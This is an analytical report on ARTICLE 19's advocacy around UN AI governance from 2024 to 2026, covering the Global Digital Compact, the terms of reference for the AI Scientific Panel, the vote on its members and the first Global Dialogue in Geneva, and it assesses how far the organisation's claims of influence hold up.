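In the adopted Compact, states commit to establish a multidisciplinary Panel with "balanced geographic representation" to assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI. The text no longer includes the six-monthly reports or the early warnings. The Dialogue will involve governments and all relevant stakeholders and meet "in the margins" of existing UN conferences, but the Compact does not specify how often. States asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary finance instead of creating a fund.

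States also changed who would design the two bodies. Under the zero draft, co-facilitators would have prepared the terms of reference in consultation with stakeholders, for the General Assembly to adopt. The final text keeps states in control of the design through "an intergovernmental process and consultations with other relevant stakeholders", and postpones that work to 2025. It also says AI governance needs a multistakeholder approach, as Oosterlinck had asked in March, though the zero draft had already used the word "multistakeholder".

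### Demands, zero draft and adopted text

| Subject | ARTICLE 19's demand in 2024 | Zero draft | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns | Refrain from them; other restrictions must comply with international law | Refrain; restrictions must be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory | Refrain from shutdowns and "measures that target Internet access"; no tests listed |
| Surveillance and encryption | No mass surveillance in public spaces; strong protection of end-to-end encryption | Laws consistent with standards on privacy, free expression and due process | Laws comply with international law |
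| Refrain-or-cease | Apply it to all digital technologies | Absent | Absent |
| IGF | Primary platform for internet governance | "Durable" forum for internet-related public policy | "Primary" multistakeholder platform for internet governance issues |
| Gender | Equality at the core, with an intersectional approach that includes LGBTQ+ people | Participation and leadership of women and girls; online violence | Fuller wording on women and girls; no intersectional approach |
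| Corporate accountability | Human rights due diligence from conception to sale and export | Due diligence and impact assessments across the life cycle | Much the same; the life cycle includes sale but not export |

The clearest gain is that the adopted text calls internet governance "multi-stakeholder in nature". The detailed standards on surveillance and encryption, the clearest loss, were already gone by Revision 1.

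The shutdown clause is harder to judge. Revision 3 still listed legality, necessity and proportionality, so states removed those principles between July and September. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* criticised the lack of any reference to human rights norms, and CCIA called the weaker language regrettable. But the promise to refrain from shutdowns is now unqualified. The Internet Society had observed that the wording in the zero draft allowed blocking and filtering within limits. The new phrase about measures targeting access might also cover the deliberate slowing of connections.

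### The September joint statement

ARTICLE 19 and 23 other organisations and individuals welcomed the Compact's adoption. They approved of its application of human rights law to digital technologies and its recognition of the multistakeholder model and the IGF. They regretted that it left out the refrain-or-cease commitment, treated gender inadequately, and presented technology as the answer to climate change while ignoring the damage from making and discarding devices. They were willing to help implement the Compact, but said this did not mean they approved of how states had negotiated it.

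Their most serious worry was that the Compact "risks being misinterpreted as undermining baseline standards". Nine months before the Compact was adopted, the UN General Assembly had unequivocally condemned blanket shutdowns in resolution 78/213, urged states not to interfere with encryption, and called for targeted surveillance to meet the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. The Compact is weaker on each of these points. In a future negotiation, a government that dislikes the 2023 wording could propose the Compact's instead and point out that world leaders approved it more recently.

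This would be a poor legal argument. States also promised in the Compact to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies and not to restrict information in ways inconsistent with their international obligations. Nothing in the text withdraws the earlier resolution. The signatories' fear is reasonable, however, when states are bargaining over agreed language.

Others who had followed the talks were more positive. A civil society participant interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* called the emphasis on human rights a major victory. ARTICLE 19 described a "robust digital future anchored by human rights" in its newsletter *How can the UN protect freedom of expression for our future?* (2024), but it regretted the diluted references to OHCHR, the absence of humanitarian and refugee law, and vague terms such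 as "trustworthiness".

### The claim about 193 states

ARTICLE 19's *International Impact Report 2024* lists as a main result that all 193 UN members accepted the organisation's "position on a human rights-based approach to AI". ARTICLE 19's *Report and Financial Statements* (2025) calls this "a direct result" of the organisation's work. The claim rests on resolution 78/265 and the Compact, both named in ARTICLE 19's *A new digital era for all*.

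Both texts apply human rights law to AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote, though CEPA notes that Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. The texts also fall well short of ARTICLE 19's position. On the same page about its impact, the organisation says that biometric mass surveillance and emotion recognition should be banned, but neither text bans them. The refrain-or-cease commitment, which the organisation quotes as proof of success, is in the resolution but not in the Compact, an omission ARTICLE 19 complained about in September.

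Credit for the commitment is also widely shared. The United States led the March resolution, and Czechia had initiated the earlier resolution in which the wording first appeared. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had recommended a moratorium, or even a ban, on AI that cannot be used in accordance with human rights law. ARTICLE 19 says it had campaigned for several years, and it may well have helped to persuade delegations, but it offers no evidence that distinguishes its influence from that of the others.

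ARTICLE 19 credits its advocacy with two specific results in the Compact. One is the call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout the technology life cycle. Oosterlinck asked for due diligence on 1 March and the zero draft included it on 1 April, which is consistent with ARTICLE 19's claim. But resolution 78/213 had already called for both measures the previous December, and the co-facilitators said they had reused agreed wording where they could, so they could have written the clause without hearing her speech.

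The other is an "overarching objective of protecting human rights". The zero draft's third objective was an "inclusive, open, safe, and secure digital space". By July, negotiators had added in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) that this space should respect, protect and promote human rights. ARTICLE 19 had already asked for human rights to run through the whole Compact, so some influence is plausible. However, this objective is one of five, and many other groups wanted the same change. The participant in the CIVICUS Lens interview said it was unclear how the final text reflected civil society's submissions.

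ARTICLE 19 has a somewhat better case for having influenced the text on connectivity, where its demand was less common. It had pressed for years for support for small and non-profit internet providers, and says it was at times the only organisation doing so. Resolution 78/213 calls for regulation that enables such providers, and the Compact mentions "local network initiatives", which the zero draft did not. But the Internet Society made a similar demand in its April 2024 comments, asking for more finance for small and locally owned providers. At the end of that year, ARTICLE 19's *Inside Expression* (2024) said that new UN resolutions on AI and connectivity "reflected many of our calls", a more modest claim that the evidence does support.

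## 2025 and 2026: The AI scientific panel and the global dialogue

The Compact left the design of the Panel and the Dialogue to negotiations in 2025. Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks, and ARTICLE 19 spoke at the first two sessions for outside groups, on 18 February and 2 April.

### The demands of February and April

In the first speech, ARTICLE 19's *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), Oosterlinck proposed four principles: both bodies should follow the multistakeholder model, protect all human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, avoid duplicating existing initiatives, and draw on the UN's existing structures and expertise, including OHCHR's. She had said much the same about the Compact in 2024.

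Her demands on the Panel were new. ARTICLE 19 wanted it to be "fully independent and free from political influence" and to include human rights experts alongside scientists from many disciplines. In April, in a speech also titled *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), she added that the Panel should not decide by consensus, because the result might be the lowest common denominator. For example, if 35 of 40 experts concluded that a type of police software was unreliable, the other five could hold up the finding until the majority softened it. ARTICLE 19 preferred outcomes that reflect the different views, although a government could then quote the five to justify ignoring the 35.

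Oosterlinck also asked both bodies to examine how concentrated computing power, data, expertise and money had become, and how to stop the powerful from using that advantage against vulnerable communities. Human rights due diligence, which ARTICLE 19 usually asks of companies, would not solve this problem, because a company could carry out every impact assessment and still control the data centres on which its competitors and some governments depend.

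### The joint letter on the zero draft

The co-facilitators published the zero draft of the resolution on 19 March 2025. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Panel would have had two committees under this draft. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee all the Panel's work, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to it.

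ARTICLE 19, six other organisations and three individuals objected in a joint letter of 4 April, *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). The signatories feared that a committee elected by governments could "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote, because the draft did not specify how much weight the advisers' contribution would carry. The advisers would have had no formal veto, so the fear was about how the committees would work in practice.

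The signatories also pointed out that the draft mentioned human rights only once. That mention gave the Dialogue the task of identifying how AI could contribute to human rights, so it covered the benefits of AI but not the harm. The draft named two other UN agencies to support the secretariat but gave OHCHR no defined role. It also did not mention high-risk uses such as predictive policing or emotion recognition.

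The draft placed the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025. As in 2024, the groups worried about access, especially for civil society from developing countries, and suggested holding it in Geneva.

The last major objection from the letter's signatories was to the description of the Dialogue as both "intergovernmental" and "multi-stakeholder". They did not want states to use the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated outcomes, which they said would duplicate work elsewhere at the UN. The International Chamber of Commerce also disliked the label, which it thought implied separate tracks for governments and everyone else (ICC, 2025). But the chamber wanted scientists from companies on the Panel, while the signatories wanted safeguards against "corporate capture".

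### How the drafts changed

Revision 1 of the resolution, in May, removed the two committees. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it also moved the first Dialogue to 2026, alongside an AI summit that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, holds in Geneva. But it added a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have discussed the Panel's work twice a year and helped choose the people who appointed its members. Revision 2 removed the Plenary.

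The signatories' worry about negotiated outcomes proved well founded within six weeks, when Revision 1 provided for a declaration on AI governance. States argued over that clause until the end of the negotiations. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes the version in Revision 3 as contentious.

| Text of the 2025 resolution | Who would choose the Panel | What states would agree on AI governance |
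|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General (20 experts) and General Assembly (40 advisers) | No negotiated text |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee, half from states' nominees and half picked by the Secretary-General | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40 people; Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
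| Revision 3, 24 June | As in Revision 2 | A separate resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in Revision 2 | A declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in Revision 2 | "Common understandings on priority areas" |

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The resolution gave the scientific panel part of the independence ARTICLE 19 wanted. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members after an open call, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their term, as the joint letter had asked. Revision 2 of the draft had only encouraged disclosure, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that Revision 3 made it compulsory. States retain some influence because the Secretary-General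 must consider their nominations and the Assembly makes the appointments.

The main gain on human rights is paragraph 4(e), which makes "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights" in AI one of the Dialogue's seven themes. This wording covers harm that AI causes, which the zero draft's did not. The change first appeared in Revision 1, soon after the joint letter, so the letter may have helped. But the co-facilitators had already included human rights among the Dialogue's functions in February, in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Paragraph 4 as a whole also directs the discussions towards sustainable development and closing digital divides, which helps those who want to put development first.

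The Panel's mandate does not mention human rights. Oosterlinck complained about this in October 2025 and asked the Secretary-General to compensate by proposing human rights experts as members. The mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, so the Panel could study human rights, but it is not required to. The resolution also excludes military AI and does not mention the concentration of power. It leaves open whether the Panel must decide by consensus.

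### The vote on the Panel's members

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United States had led the drafting of resolution 78/265 two years earlier but now called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate invoked sovereignty and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain, also speaking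 for Costa Rica, replied that AI makes countries depend on one another and that no state could build the necessary governance alone.

The American objection does not fit the Panel well, because the resolution requires the Panel's annual report to be "non-prescriptive". The Panel therefore cannot recommend rules, let alone impose them. The objection applies better to the "common understandings", which some governments might hope to turn into rules later. The United States also counted human rights among the UN's core missions, so it could hardly object to an inquiry into AI's effects on them.

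Ukraine objected to one member, whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said this member managed a leading state-owned bank. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests but does not specify who decides whether a conflict is serious or what should happen if it is. The United Kingdom asked the members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, which would also answer ARTICLE 19's question about consensus.

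### Human rights in the Panel's work

The Panel does have relevant expertise. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression. IPS also lists human rights experts among the members. But the resolution reserves no seats for human rights experts, so the Panel could lose this expertise when the members' terms end in February 2029.

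The Panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). The United Nations lists human rights, information and democracy as one of its seven domains, so the report covers human rights despite the omission that ARTICLE 19 had complained about. The Panel also questioned whether existing liability rules can hold transnational companies responsible for harm from their AI products, and warned that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality. Civil society groups cited both points in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

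The Panel at least gathered evidence on concentration, as ARTICLE 19 had asked in 2025, and found that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. But the Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, called the report worse than a disappointment because it retreated into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies". The governments that drafted the mandate are partly responsible for this, since a Panel that must not prescribe policy can hardly call for breaking up companies. It could still have explained what breaking them up would probably achieve.

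### The Dialogue's agenda

The co-chairs of each Dialogue choose its main topics, so a theme in the resolution may receive little time in a given year. In ARTICLE 19's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (March 2026), Oosterlinck therefore asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality. She also proposed a permanent advisory group of governments and other stakeholders, modelled on the one that serves the IGF. Such a group would give non-government stakeholders a regular part in planning the meetings, but no vote on any text that states negotiated.

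ARTICLE 19 also belongs to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, a group of 25 civil society organisations from richer and poorer countries. In its 7 May submission, the coalition repeated the request for a standing item and asked for non-governmental participants to get at least half of the speaking time (Global Digital Rights Coalition, 2026). It "strongly" advised the Dialogue to recommend red lines for AI uses that do not comply with human rights law. It also wanted standards for implementing the moratoria on high-risk AI that OHCHR had called for.

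The coalition urged the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" of past AI summits. It wanted governments to deal with harm that people already suffer, such as exploitative data-labelling work and online violence against women, rather than "hypothetical future risks". The coalition draws this contrast too sharply, although a two-day meeting has little time and people without the means to attend are easily overlooked. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the Panel warned in July that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, and some kinds of harm are too severe to wait for. ARTICLE 19 itself wants governments to ban emotion recognition at the design stage, before a product has hurt anyone.

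### Red lines without negotiations

The request for red lines is in tension with the joint letter of April 2025, in which ARTICLE 19 and its allies opposed any use of the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated outcomes. All seven signatories of that letter belong to the coalition that, 13 months later, wanted the Dialogue to recommend prohibitions.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a recommendation is not a regulation and the coalition wanted the Dialogue to apply existing human rights law rather than invent new rules. Oosterlinck had also asked for "tangible outcomes" in April 2025. However, it is unclear who would issue the recommendations. The resolution provides for only two written results from the Dialogue, the co-chairs' summary of each meeting and the common understandings that states are to agree after consultations in 2027.

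A list of banned uses in the summary would carry only the co-chairs' authority, and governments could ignore it. The same list would carry more weight in the common understandings, but governments would have negotiated it, including those that use the technologies. In May the coalition did not say which it preferred. After the July meeting, it and four other coalitions asked the co-chairs to put red lines in the summary. That is consistent with the 2025 letter but would produce a weaker result.

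### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to more than 4,200 in EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis, *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Some counts may include people who registered but did not attend.

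Human rights was the topic of one of the four thematic sessions, which OHCHR and the World Bank helped to organise. This came close to the agenda item ARTICLE 19 wanted, at least for this year. Two other members of its coalition, ICNL and Global Partners Digital (2026), used the occasion to call for red lines.

Oosterlinck spoke in the human rights session too, but on behalf of the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), a network that supports more than 200 media organisations. Her speech was mainly about journalism, including fair compensation for AI's use of news reporting (GFMD, 2026). ARTICLE 19 appears to have issued no statement on the Dialogue in its own name since July.

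Governments differed over how to describe the purpose of AI governance. EJIL: Talk! found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI "grounded in international human rights law" in their statements. The statements of Türkiye, Japan, the G77 and China, and a group of states promoting AI capacity-building did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

Wealth alone does not explain this split, since Japan is rich and Uruguay delivered the G77 statement as well as its own. A bloc that has to agree on one text may leave out a subject that some members would raise on their own. Leaving a subject out is also weaker evidence of disagreement than openly opposing it. The Group of 77 (2026) called human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law "essential". But it put governments at the centre of the process and asked for full respect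 for sovereignty and "policy space", meaning governments' freedom to choose their own policies.

### The case for putting development first

The G77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". They argued that AI could improve schools, hospitals and farming, but only in countries with the infrastructure, skills and money to use it. They wanted permanent support for capacity-building, technology transfer and voluntary financing, and proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to them.

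The South Centre, a policy research organisation of developing countries, made the demands more specific in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked for the global AI fund that the Compact had not created. It also asked states to make technology transfer mandatory and to help poorer countries build their own institutions to test AI systems. It warned that these countries may otherwise come to depend on foreign products trained on their own national data.

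The argument is strong even on ARTICLE 19's terms. A regulator without engineers cannot check whether a welfare system discriminates, and a right to appeal means little if no one in the country can examine the software. EJIL: Talk! described access to AI as the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Diplomats can also measure such commitments more easily than respect for free expression.

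Capacity can also serve repression. Computing power and trained staff would help a government detect tax fraud or monitor its critics, and neither statement includes a safeguard that distinguishes the two. The South Centre wants states to treat training data as a "sovereign resource". That might help a country bargain with foreign companies, but it could also make surveillance easier, a risk ARTICLE 19 raised about data-storage rules in its 2023 submission. The G77 and China also wanted to promote "information integrity", which raises the concerns about disinformation laws that ARTICLE 19 voiced in the same submission.

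ARTICLE 19 and the G77 and China bloc agree that too few actors control AI. The bloc emphasises the countries that lack computing power, while ARTICLE 19 is more concerned with the people on whom companies and governments use AI.

### The read-out and the co-chairs' summary

Five civil society coalitions, including ARTICLE 19's, published a joint read-out on 31 July. They welcomed the Dialogue but found that human rights received uneven attention across the sessions. Women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation, and governments and other participants had few chances to respond to each other directly.

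The coalitions asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI for which a ban or moratorium was justified. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, some forms of social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last is a classic AI safety concern, so the coalitions were looking beyond existing harms. AI that enables lethal force is partly outside the Dialogue's remit because the resolution excludes military AI. Emotion recognition, the technology ARTICLE 19 has campaigned hardest against, is missing, although the coalitions said the list was not exhaustive.

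The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence they identified: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None of the four names a prohibited use. On human rights, the co-chairs wrote that respecting and protecting them, and in particular protecting children from AI-related harm, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than the Compact, in which states promised to uphold human rights law at every stage. The co-chairs probably emphasised children because few governments would argue against protecting them.

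According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, will hold the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also lead the consultations on common understandings, which will contribute to the General Assembly's review of the Compact in September 2027. The five coalitions have asked the secretariat to help participants, especially those from developing countries, get visas.
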